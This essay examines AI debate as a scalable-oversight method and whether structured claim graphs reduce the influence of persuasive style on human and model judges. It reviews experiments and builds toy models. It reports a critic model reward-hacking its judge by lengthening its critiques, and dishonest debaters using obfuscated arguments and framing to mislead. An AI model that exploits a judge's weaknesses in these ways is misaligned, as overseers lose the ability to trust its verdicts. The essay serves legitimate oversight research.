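# Whether structured claim formats blunt persuasive style in AI debate

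## AI debate, claim graphs and what counts as style

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The debater that convinces the judge earns the reward, so if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, training should push the debaters toward honesty.

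In the best-known experiments on AI debate, the debaters write ordinary prose, so they can win by being fluent, sounding confident or writing more, none of which has much to do with being right. One proposed remedy replaces the prose with a claim graph, a set of short, separate claims with links showing which claims support or attack others. Whether this would help depends on what counts as style and on whether style was what misled the judge.

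### Why the judge is weaker

Much of how AI assistants behave comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that when they can't, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that people will often be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system's behaviour is desirable, or whether the system's justification for it is sound. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can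 supervise a stronger system.

The overseer can be a model instead of a person. Human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues already suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think it natural that developers would use a previous-generation model to judge the next one during training. The judge would then, almost by definition, be weaker than the model it judges.

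Experimenters usually have to create the gap between debater and judge artificially. One way is to let the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. Another is to pair a strong debater with a less capable judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this by having non-experts judge debates between copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Hiding a text is a convenient substitute for a gap in ability, but the results may not carry over to judges who couldn't follow the reasoning even if they had every document.

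All of this work is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### From question to verdict

The 2018 version of AI debate is a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

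Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt quite sure after any of these statements and been wrong, because they hadn't thought of the passport or didn't know about the expedited service.

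The exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice (beaches, prices, Hawaii). The full set of considerations forms an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. If both debaters pick their strongest reply at every step, how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can judge from one game between two Go professionals which of them is probably stronger. In the mathematical version of the argument, a judge who can only check a finished answer, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the question, can handle the class of problems called NP. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that includes problems such as perfect play in turn-limited Go. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect trained models to get that far.

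Later experiments changed one important rule by having the researchers assign the answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. A language model argued for each answer. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a tool marked whether each quotation matched the text. The judge, who had not read the story, then read the transcript and chose an answer.

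In each of these debates, one side argues for a falsehood. The 2018 proposal did not require this, and both debaters could defend the same answer. Researchers make one side lie because it creates a clean test. If an honest debater beats the best available liar, then training a system to win gives it a reason to be honest.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one expert the judge can't trust and no one to contradict it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore measures what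 an opponent adds.

### The bet on refutation

AI debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They had no proof of this for human judges and called it an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues' most intuitive case for debate is a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. Both debaters see the photograph, but the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is telling the truth, says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who must defend "dog", can't admit that, so he says it's a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom edge of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the previous one and the surrounding picture, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying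 extremely difficult.

Debates about cats and dogs are an easy case for the theory because the dispute always comes down to something the judge can look at. The same paper lists reasons to worry about harder questions, including that judges may believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. The hope was that two strong debaters would have to find subtle arguments and counterpoints to be convincing, and that "misleading salesmanship" would lose. Persuasive style is a difficult case for that hope because it is much less clear how an opponent would refute a tone of voice than a false claim.

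The claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to style. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call these obfuscated arguments. The debates already used a structured format, which is a reason not to expect too much from structure alone.

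### A claim graph in five nodes

In a claim graph, each node holds one claim and each edge records that one claim supports or attacks another. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for ranking arguments, gives the standard formal version: a finite set of arguments *A*, an attack relation *R*⁻ and a support relation *R*⁺, each a set of ordered pairs from *A*. Here is the vacation debate in that form, with one further reply from Alice (node 5) added to the original.

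| Node | Debater | Claim | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | Bali is the better destination. | none |
| 2 | Bob | Bali is warmer than Alaska. | supports 1 |
| 3 | Alice | The passport will not arrive in time for Bali. | attacks 1 |
| 4 | Bob | Expedited service will deliver the passport in time. | attacks 3 |
| 5 | Alice | The passport office has suspended expedited service. | attacks 4 |

It matters who makes the claim graph, and the debaters can do it themselves. In Barnes and Christiano's format, each debater states a set of claims and may object to the other's, and the next round focuses on one claim and the objection to it. They introduced this structure because dishonest debaters kept steering away from the weak parts of their case when they argued in free text. UK AISI describes a variant called prover-estimator debate, in which one debater produces the subclaims for a conclusion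 and the other assigns each subclaim a probability.

Alternatively, the debaters write prose and a separate extractor turns it into a graph. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes one such system, which takes text already divided into claims and premises and identifies which ones support or attack which others. Extraction introduces errors, and so does checking the extracted graphs. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) found that a language model reviewing argument graphs wrongly flagged almost one in ten of the correct ones.

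Alternatively, the judge can build the graph. In Misra and colleagues' system, the judge model reads the arguments in pairs and scores how strongly each attacks the other. A fixed formula then computes the ranking.

These arrangements affect persuasive style very differently. If debaters write the nodes, each node keeps their phrasing. An extractor that rewrites the claims replaces the debaters' phrasing with its own and may drop an important qualification. A judge that builds the graph has to read the debaters' wording first, so any influence of that wording may carry into the scores.

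### Where style stops and content starts

A debater chooses its evidence, the points it makes from that evidence and their order, and its wording. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to separate these choices in debates about detective stories with known culprits. Both debaters worked from the same story and could not invent facts. A content plan set what each speech argued and which facts it used, and a style plan set how to express it.

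Some manipulations, such as adding professional-sounding jargon to test whether it sways people, required changing only the style plan. Length and anchoring were harder to separate from content. A longer speech needed an extra supporting reason to fill it, and exploiting anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one heard first, meant changing where information appeared in the argument. The style plans also covered logical fallacies such as the straw man and the false dilemma, which many readers would call bad reasoning rather than style.

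A claim graph mainly limits the effect of wording. It also reduces the effect of order, although someone still has to decide which node the judge sees first. The choice of points is left largely to whoever writes the nodes. Barnes and Christiano encountered debaters who made only correct claims but still left a misleading overall impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how human overseers interpret it, even when the protocol reaches the correct verdict.

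Persuasive style, then, means features of presentation, such as fluency, confident tone, length and framing, that can sway a judge without adding evidence. The last three words carry most of the weight, and they are hard to apply. Take two sentences:

- The passport will certainly arrive in time.
- The passport will probably arrive in time.

A format that strips out confident tone turns "The passport will certainly arrive in time" into "The passport will arrive in time." The judge loses nothing if the debater wrote "certainly" only for effect. But if one debater had grounds for near-certainty and the other for a 60% chance, removing the adverb hides that difference, and it may have been the most useful word in the sentence. When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack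 a weak point only if the debater making it had overstated that confidence.

When debaters state their confidence, the scoring needs to reward honest probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim whose honest probability is 98%, which a dishonest debater puts at 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever put more probability on what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a debater does best on average by reporting its real probability. Removing the stated probabilities would also stop the exaggeration, but it would remove the honest estimate too.

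### Winning without being right

Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's vote, whether or not its answer is true. Truth advantage is how much more often it wins when assigned the true answer than when assigned the false one. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer.

Suppose a debater meets the same opponent many times and gets the true answer in half the debates. Write *T* for its win rate with the true answer and *F* for its win rate with the false one. Its persuasiveness is (*T* + *F*)/2 and its truth advantage is *T* − *F*. The judge is right whenever the debater wins with the truth or loses with the falsehood, so

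judge accuracy = (*T* + 1 − *F*)/2 = ½ + (*T* − *F*)/2.

Persuasiveness doesn't appear in the result. Some invented numbers show what that allows:

| What the debater learns | *T* | *F* | Persuasiveness | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points | 60% |
| A confident tone that helps equally on both sides | 75% | 55% | 65% | 20 points | 60% |
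| A confident tone that mostly helps the false side | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points | 50% |
| Finding better evidence, which mostly helps the true side | 85% | 45% | 65% | 40 points | 70% |

The last three debaters are equally persuasive, so they can't be told apart by win rate alone. But win rate is the only quantity here that a developer can measure without knowing the right answers, which is why training tends to optimize for it.

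Khan and colleagues use slightly different measures. They convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and define the truth advantage as a debater's rating when arguing for correct answers minus its rating when arguing for incorrect ones. To measure judge accuracy, they have a debater argue against a copy of itself. Both sides then have the same persuasive techniques, so the result depends on whether those techniques help the correct answer or the incorrect one more.

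In early training runs, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for persuading a judge model that a solution to a mathematics problem was wrong, and set no limit on the length of its critiques. The critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. If a judge always sides with the critic, its verdict doesn't depend on the mathematics, and it is right only when the solution happens to be wrong.

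## How a claim graph could take style away from the judge

A critic that wins by writing more is exploiting a feature of the text that the judge can see but doesn't need. Carro and colleagues call this kind of failure judge hacking. The obvious fix is to hide such features from the judge. A length limit would deal with only one of them, since a critic can still learn to sound certain, and one that has to sound neutral can still arrange its points into a better story. A claim graph would remove many exploitable features at once, before anyone knows which ones a debater would have found.

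The people who favour structured formats mostly arrived at them for other reasons.

### Where the idea comes from

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, asks whether limiting what debaters may say would make debates easier to judge. They suggest that people might do better with "calm, factual statements" than with debates designed to stir strong emotions, but add that the opposite could be true. They think of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Judges who can follow corrections improve when two debaters point out mistakes, while judges who accept whatever fits their biases get worse because the debaters learn to supply it. Irving and Askell call the threshold between these cases only an intuition. If it is roughly right, a format that makes it harder for debaters to appeal to bias could determine whether debate helps or harms the judgment of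 someone near the threshold.

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe turning to structured formats after seeing free-text debates fail. In their early debates, the debaters took turns making statements of up to 350 characters, or about 60 words. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered, and debaters often repeated the strongest part of their case in slightly different words. The length limit evidently wasn't enough to prevent these problems.

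Misra and colleagues give the clearest recent statement of the argument as it applies to model judges. They suspect that what they call holistic judging, where a model gives one verdict or ranking after reading a whole debate, mixes the structure of the argument with verbosity, tone and narrative coherence. As evidence, they show that judge models disagree. In one debate with twenty arguments, one model ranked an argument 5th and another ranked it 20th. Style could explain this, but the models could also be weighing the same evidence differently, and the experiment didn't vary style to test which was true. Their alternative method also deliberately excludes truth from its scores.

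The oldest version of this idea comes from argument mapping, the practice of drawing an argument as a diagram of claims, reasons and objections. In *Why are legal arguments so hard to follow*, van Gelder (2009) complains that prose has no standard way to signal how one statement bears on another. "However" and "but" can each signal several relationships, and writers leave some premises unstated. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder add that faults are plain to see in a bad map but hidden in dense prose. They cite a meta-analysis in which courses with intensive argument mapping raised critical-thinking scores by about 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice the typical effect of a critical-thinking course. However, those students spent a course building maps, while a debate judge would only read one. Irving and Askell also mention argument mapping, but as a way to train judges.

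Mapping enthusiasts also give a reason for caution. *Why visual representations of reasoning are more effective than prose* (2009) quotes van Gelder's view that extracting the structure of evidence from prose is very difficult and that people, including those trained in mapping, mostly do it badly. If so, a graph could help judges, but whoever turns the debate into a graph has to extract that structure too.

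### Converting one speech

Here is a 120-word speech, written for illustration, in which Bob defends Bali against Alaska.

> Let's be honest about what you are asking. You have had a long, grey year and you want to be warm. Bali in January averages about 27 degrees. Alaska, let me remind you, is frozen. Yes, January is the rainy season in Bali, but the showers usually pass within hours. Now my opponent will wave a passport at you, as though paperwork ever stopped a determined traveller. Expedited service usually takes two weeks, and you leave in five. There is simply no doubt about it. So picture yourself swimming before breakfast, and then picture yourself scraping ice off a rental car. Bali is warm, Alaska is frozen, and your passport will arrive with time to spare. The choice makes itself.

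van Gelder (2007) lists what an argument map generally requires: separate claims in full sentences, no material from outside the reasoning, a clearly marked main contention, a link wherever one claim bears directly on another, and a written statement of anything the argument assumes. With one addition, merging duplicates, that list works as a procedure.

The first step is to give each assertion its own sentence, which keeps all the facts but removes the pacing. Bob concedes the rain and dismisses it in the same sentence. After the split, "January is the rainy season in Bali" stands alone, and the judge can consider how much it matters.

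Next, the converter deletes whatever isn't part of the reasoning. That includes "Let's be honest", "let me remind you", "There is simply no doubt about it" and the two invitations to picture something. This removes most of the tone. The jibe about the passport contains the objection that Bob is answering, so the converter has to keep the objection and drop the waving. The long, grey year might be decoration or a reason for wanting sun, and the version below leaves it out.

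Merging duplicates removes most of the second-to-last sentence, which repeats that Bali is warm and Alaska is frozen. The figure of 27 degrees stays because a judge could look it up. Bob's claim that the passport will arrive in time also stays, because he states it only in that sentence. An automatic filter that deleted closing summaries would have lost that claim.

The edges then replace "yes", "but", "now" and "so" with the labels "supports" and "attacks". The graph also loses the order of the speech, so it doesn't show that Bob began with the traveller's bad year and mentioned the passport only after the warm weather had made its impression.

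The last step adds an assumption that Bob never states. Two weeks fits comfortably within five only if the traveller can apply soon. Writing this down gives Alice a claim to attack, and it may help the judge more than all the deletions.

| Node | Claim | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bali is the better destination in January. | none |
| 2 | The traveller wants warm weather. | supports 1 |
| 3 | Bali averages about 27 degrees in January. | supports 1 |
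| 4 | Alaska is frozen in January. | supports 1 |
| 5 | January is the rainy season in Bali. | attacks 1 |
| 6 | The showers usually pass within hours. | attacks 5 |
| 7 | The passport will not arrive in time. | attacks 1 |
| 8 | The passport will arrive before departure. | attacks 7 |
| 9 | Expedited service usually takes two weeks. | supports 8 |
| 10 | The traveller leaves in five weeks. | supports 8 |
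| 11 | The traveller can apply this week. | supports 8 |

The graph has 68 words, including six that Bob never said. It isn't quite accurate, even with an easy example and a careful converter. Node 6 denies that the rain matters much, not that January is the rainy season, and a graph whose edges can only join two nodes can't represent that kind of objection. (Barnes and colleagues let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to particular claims, which would help.) Nodes 2 and 3 support node 1 only in combination, because 27 degrees doesn't appeal to someone who hates heat. A converter designed to shorten sentences might also cut both uses of "usually", which would make two of Bob's claims stronger than he made them.

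Much heavier compression is normal when the aim is a quick overview. *Parsing Graphical Summaries from Argumentative Dialogues* (Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas, 2024) uses 590 debates from a website that publishes arguments for and against controversial proposals. In the simpler version of the data, the average debate had 1,365 words in seven comments, and the summaries in its graph totalled 105 words, or about 15 per node. In the paper's main example, on whether housewives should receive pay, one comment values a homemaker's work at around £30,000 a year. The node for that comment, "Housewives are entitled to pay," omits the figure, which was the only part a judge could have checked. Language models also did worse at producing the graphs when the trees had two levels instead of one, which isn't encouraging for debates with several rounds of rebuttal.

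### The rules that do the work

A claim graph blunts persuasive style through its rules about what may go in a box and how the judge reads it, so just drawing boxes and arrows around Bob's original paragraphs would accomplish very little.

| Rule | Style feature it targets | What it may remove by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One assertion per node | Fluency and pacing | Qualifications that apply to several claims |
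| Word cap | Length, imagery and asides | Context that fixes what a claim means |
| No duplicates | Repetition | Independent confirmation of the same fact |
| Typed edges | Connecting words that suggest a link without stating it | Relations other than support and attack |
| Local judgment | Overall tone, order and story | Evidence that counts only in combination |

The word cap goes back to Irving and colleagues, but Barnes and colleagues set a stricter limit. A debater's main claim and its two to four supporting claims had to fit into 250 characters in total, or about two sentences. In the back-and-forth debates that Misra and colleagues generated, the average argument ran to 95 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each node was still long enough to have a tone of voice, so their experiments test local judgment but not short claims.

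*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) observes that further text from one side can inform the judge, mislead them or nudge them toward agreement. A cap on length therefore removes useful information along with the misleading and persuasive effects. It can also create ambiguity, as Barnes and colleagues found in a debate about an iceberg that contained a large air bubble. "The iceberg's displacement" meant different things depending on whether the iceberg included the air, and 250 characters left little room to say which, so a debater could switch between meanings.

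The case for banning duplicates comes from discussions among AI agents. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tries to explain why letting several agents debate made their evaluations less robust. Its suggested causes include a dominant tone, a large volume of redundant text, and a point that one agent introduces early and then reinforces until the others organise their discussion around it. It also lists "more structured expression" as a source of undue influence. Since a tidy layout can itself be persuasive, it matters that both debaters have to use the same one.

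Typed edges show a judge which arguments support or attack which others. For its experiments, *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) removed these edges by flattening finished argument graphs into dialogues. The conversion kept the wording and order of the arguments but deleted every support and attack link, so the model had to work out from the text alone which argument answered which, as any judge reading prose must. But an edge is also an assertion by the debater who draws it. Bob can label an argument "supports" when it doesn't support the claim, so the label helps only if somebody checks it.

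Local judgment means scoring one node or one edge at a time, and it is probably the most powerful of the five rules. A judge who sees only one link can't be swayed by the speech around it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example from code review. Suppose two debaters disagree about a large change to a program, and one claims that a function returns the wrong value for a given input. If they narrow the dispute to one checkable fact, the judge can settle it without understanding the whole change.

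The research organisation Ought (2020) ran an early test of a similar method. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and built a tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant saw only one step of the tree, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. Across 49 reviews, accuracy was 55% when participants saw the bare claim, 65% with one level of evidence and 69% with two. The researchers chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the results, which inflates all three numbers, and participants disagreed widely about individual steps. Nobody judged the same arguments as prose, so the experiment can't show whether the format reduced the influence of style.

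Ought's experiment is much more informative about what a tree loses. One review described a woman's series of miserable encounters with unpleasant people. The paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable to the film, but no single sentence showed this, so a short quotation couldn't convey it. In another review, Ebert called some activists "kids" and "brats". An expert quoted those words to support the false claim that the activists were in high school, and the evidence against it was scattered through the review. Worse, rebuttals could contain only quotations, so there was no way to point out that nothing in the review supported a claim. In eight of the nine cases where participants accepted a false claim, they had overlooked missing evidence. A claim graph for AI debate would need to let debaters point out missing evidence in their own words.

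An easier option is to keep the prose and change how the judge evaluates it. Liu and colleagues propose testing a checklist that has judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they give a verdict. This would lose no content, but the judge would still see every stylistic trick.

### When removing style raises accuracy

A toy model shows how the gains and losses trade off. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that

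log-odds of a correct verdict = evidence term + style term.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The style term is positive when the true side has the better presentation and negative when the false side does. Liu and colleagues analyse their experiment with an equation of the same form, a baseline plus a term whose sign depends on which side received the manipulation.

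We set the evidence term to 1.0 and the style term to +1 or −1. We also assume that a claim graph removes the style term completely, which is generous because some persuasion will survive in how debaters choose and word their nodes.

| Situation | Accuracy with prose | Accuracy with a claim graph |
|---|---|---|
| Each side has the better style equally often | 69% | 73% |
| The true side has the better style 80% of the time | 80% | 73% |
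| The false side has the better style 80% of the time | 58% | 73% |
| Each side has the better style equally often, and conversion cuts the evidence term to 0.6 | 69% | 65% |

In the top row, style favours neither side and still does damage. When the true side has the better style, accuracy rises from 73% to 88%, a gain of 15 points. When the false side has it, accuracy falls from 73% to 50%, a loss of 23. (If style instead added the same number of percentage points to a debater's win rate on both sides, accuracy wouldn't change.)

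The second row is a problem for claim graphs. If honest debaters usually present their case better, perhaps because a true story is easier to tell smoothly, then style is a clue to which side is right, and a judge is sensible to follow it. If no evidence is lost in conversion, the judge does equally well with either format when the true side has the better style about 61% of the time. Above that, blunting style makes the judge worse.

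That percentage may change with training, which rewards both sides for whatever wins. A clue that works with untrained debaters could stop working once the liars learn to imitate it. This seems to me the best reason to remove a feature that currently helps the judge.

The bottom row shows the effect of a lossy conversion. When style is neutral, the graph is more accurate than prose only if at least 80% of the evidence term survives. With smaller style effects, even less of the evidence term can be lost. A style term of ±1 shifts verdicts by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured. Shrinking the term to match their result (about ±0.44) gives 72% accuracy with prose, so removing the effect of style completely would add only about one point, and losing more than roughly 4% of the evidence term would cancel that gain. But their manipulations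 came from prompts. A debater trained against a particular judge might find much stronger ones, and with a style term of ±2, accuracy with prose would drop to 61%.

The case for claim graphs therefore depends on how much style moves judges, how often the better style belongs to the true side, and how much content the conversion loses. The last is the easiest to neglect, because a judge can reach the correct verdict without finding the real flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on scalable oversight checks only the verdict. They assembled long solutions to difficult problems in which experts had identified the errors. Researchers could convert those solutions into claim graphs and count how many of the errors remain.

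## How much style moves human and model judges

The figure of 8.6 percentage points comes from Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, probably the most direct measurement of how much presentation can sway people who judge AI debates. It is easy to misread as the effect of style alone, but some of the rewritten speeches contained new reasons as well as new wording, and a claim graph would have kept those reasons.

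### The detective-story experiment

Liu and colleagues used four short mysteries with published solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways: making them longer (verbosity), repeatedly returning to a fact from the opening (anchoring), using professional-sounding jargon, or relying on a logical fallacy. They made two versions of each rewrite for both sides of every story, which produced 64 rewritten debates to compare with the four originals.

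Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the mystery, and chose the side that seemed to be accusing the culprit. A correct choice earned 50 cents. Participants chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker had the rewritten speeches, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker had them. Half of that 17.2-point gap is the reported shift of 8.6 points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

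The untouched debates don't fit this pattern well. Of the 72 people who read one, 70.8% chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker's text was rewritten. Taken at face value, this means rewriting helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all. But with so few readers, the percentage could easily be ten points off, and the comparison between the two rewritten groups doesn't depend on it.

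Average accuracy barely changed, from 51% in the untouched debates to 52% in the rewritten ones. This is expected, because half the rewrites helped the true side and half helped the false one. The experiment therefore shows that a debater can gain votes through presentation, but not that dishonest debaters gain more than honest ones, which would make judges less accurate.

The judges were also close to guessing, since 51% is near chance when there are two answers, and a push of a given strength changes the most verdicts when judges are undecided. In Liu and colleagues' logistic model, the same push would shift accuracy by only about 5 points for judges who were otherwise right 85% of the time.

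The researchers also screened the rewrites before showing them to people. Six language models judged every debate, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if at least one model switched toward the rewritten side and none switched away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore describe rewrites that had already swayed at least one model, and a jargon-heavy speech picked at random would presumably have less effect. Results varied a lot even among the rewrites they kept. In a debate about a story involving a stolen school trophy, one jargon rewrite for the false side switched five of the six models from the right answer to the wrong one, while another for the same side and to the same specification switched only one. A debater in training can try thousands of versions and keep whichever wins, so the screened rewrites may be closer than a random sample to the situation that worries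 safety researchers.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not answer the rewrite, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged. When one debater presented a false dilemma, nobody could point out the third option. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judgments even when the opposing side has a chance to respond, but their opponents could respond only to the underlying accusation. AI debate depends on debaters refuting each other, and this experiment measures what happens when one part of a speech goes unrefuted.

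Participants were also poor at spotting the rewriting. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched one. Only 30% could name the rewritten side, and only 11% could name the technique. Those who correctly named the rewritten side had voted for it less often than the others had (48% against 63%). Recognising a trick may protect people from it, or people may be readier to call a debater biased when they have just voted against it.

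Spotting the rewritten side didn't help participants judge correctly. Those who spotted it were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. If honest and dishonest debaters use the same tricks equally often, noticing a trick doesn't help a judge tell which of them is lying. Experience of judging debates didn't reliably help either, and participants who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

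### Wording, content and order

Of the four manipulations, only the jargon is close to pure style.

| Manipulation | What changed in the speeches | Mostly a change of | Estimated shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Legal or forensic vocabulary replaced ordinary words | Wording | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | The debater gained a second supporting reason, with its own facts | Content | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
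| Fallacies | The debater used a faulty inference, such as a straw man | Content | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Anchoring | The argument and the rebuttal both opened with the same interpretation of the facts | Order and emphasis | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |

No single effect was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. About 75 people saw each manipulation, so the jargon result is compatible with both no effect and an effect twice the pooled figure. These results are weak evidence of how much a format that removes wording would reduce the influence of style.

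A claim graph wouldn't necessarily remove the jargon either, because a debater that writes its own nodes can put "localized temporal inconsistency" in one as easily as in a paragraph.

The longer speeches are harder to count as style, because a judge who moves toward the side with two relevant reasons rather than one isn't making an obvious mistake. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had prepared a second reason for each accusation and let only one debater use it.

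The graph might help expose fallacies. An argument that assumes its own conclusion would become two nearly identical claims joined by a support edge. A straw man would become an attack on a claim that the opponent never made, though the judge would still have to notice either one. A strict format would suppress anchoring more directly than other manipulations, because a debater who can state each claim only once can't keep coming back to it.

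A better test of style would hold the content fixed and check that it stayed fixed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in model judges, comes close. Four of its seven manipulations only attach a note to an answer and a fifth inserts citation markers, so all five leave the original prose unchanged. The other two, verbosity and sentiment, edit the prose. For those, six computer science graduate students compared 500 pairs of answers and rated whether the edits had made the answers worse.

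Some of the wrong verdicts in the detective stories came from weighing the evidence badly, which is a different problem. In one story, Fiona steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom. She was wearing pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet, while the innocent colonel was wearing a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 participants who explained their choice by physical evidence, 29 picked Fiona, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of the rest had focused on the pockets. A claim graph would show "The colonel's suit had large pockets" and "Fiona's heels dent the carpet" as equally plain nodes, and a judge could still be misled by the pockets.

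Across all four stories, participants who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But most of them had read one of the two easier debates, so the gap doesn't show that judges should concentrate on physical evidence. They also sided with the rewritten side as often as other participants did, in 31 of 45 cases.

### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order affected participants' accuracy more than any of the rewrites did. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates that were not rewritten, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%.

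There is a catch, though. Each story had one fixed speaking order. The debater with the true answer opened in two stories, and the debater with the false answer opened in the other two. The comparison between orders is therefore also a comparison between two pairs of stories, and if the second pair simply made for more misleading debates, the numbers would look the same. (The main result doesn't have this problem, because every story appeared with each side rewritten.)

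Two pieces of evidence count against that explanation. Readers of the full stories on the website that published them didn't find the second pair harder. They voted the culprit guilty over the innocent suspect by 1,161 to 190 in the trophy story and by 1,040 to 913 in the necklace story. The six screening models also did better on the untouched debates from the second pair, with 8 of 12 verdicts correct against 5 of 12 for the first pair. So the order effect is probably real, but four stories can't establish its size. Running every debate in both orders would have settled it.

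Model judges can be sensitive to order in AI debates too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had models judge debates about Covid and climate claims. Debate gave steadier results than consultancy, but how well GPT-4o judged depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first.

If order matters this much, a developer can correct for it by showing the judge each debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts. This takes much less work than building a claim graph. A graph makes reordering easier, since its nodes don't depend on a sequence of speeches, but reordering also works for prose debates in which both sides write at the same time.

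### Confidence, fluency and length as cues to truth

Decades before anyone proposed AI debate, psychologists had found that people treat presentation as evidence. The best-known example is the confident eyewitness. *Does Eyewitness Confidence Calibration Vary by Target Race?* describes a classic experiment by Cutler, Penrod and Stuve in which mock jurors heard about ten factors that affect whether an identification is accurate. Only the witness's confidence consistently changed how accurate the jurors thought the witness was and how guilty they thought the defendant was. In *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, a representative survey of the US population, 37.1% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict someone. All 16 memory experts who answered the same question disagreed.

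Confidence can be a useful cue to accuracy. People are more often right when they feel surer than usual, and an eyewitness's confidence can be a good guide if nothing has contaminated their memory. The survey paper explains that people differ in how confident they generally sound, so comparing two people's confidence is less informative than comparing one person's confidence on two occasions. A debate judge has to compare two speakers, both of whom want to win.

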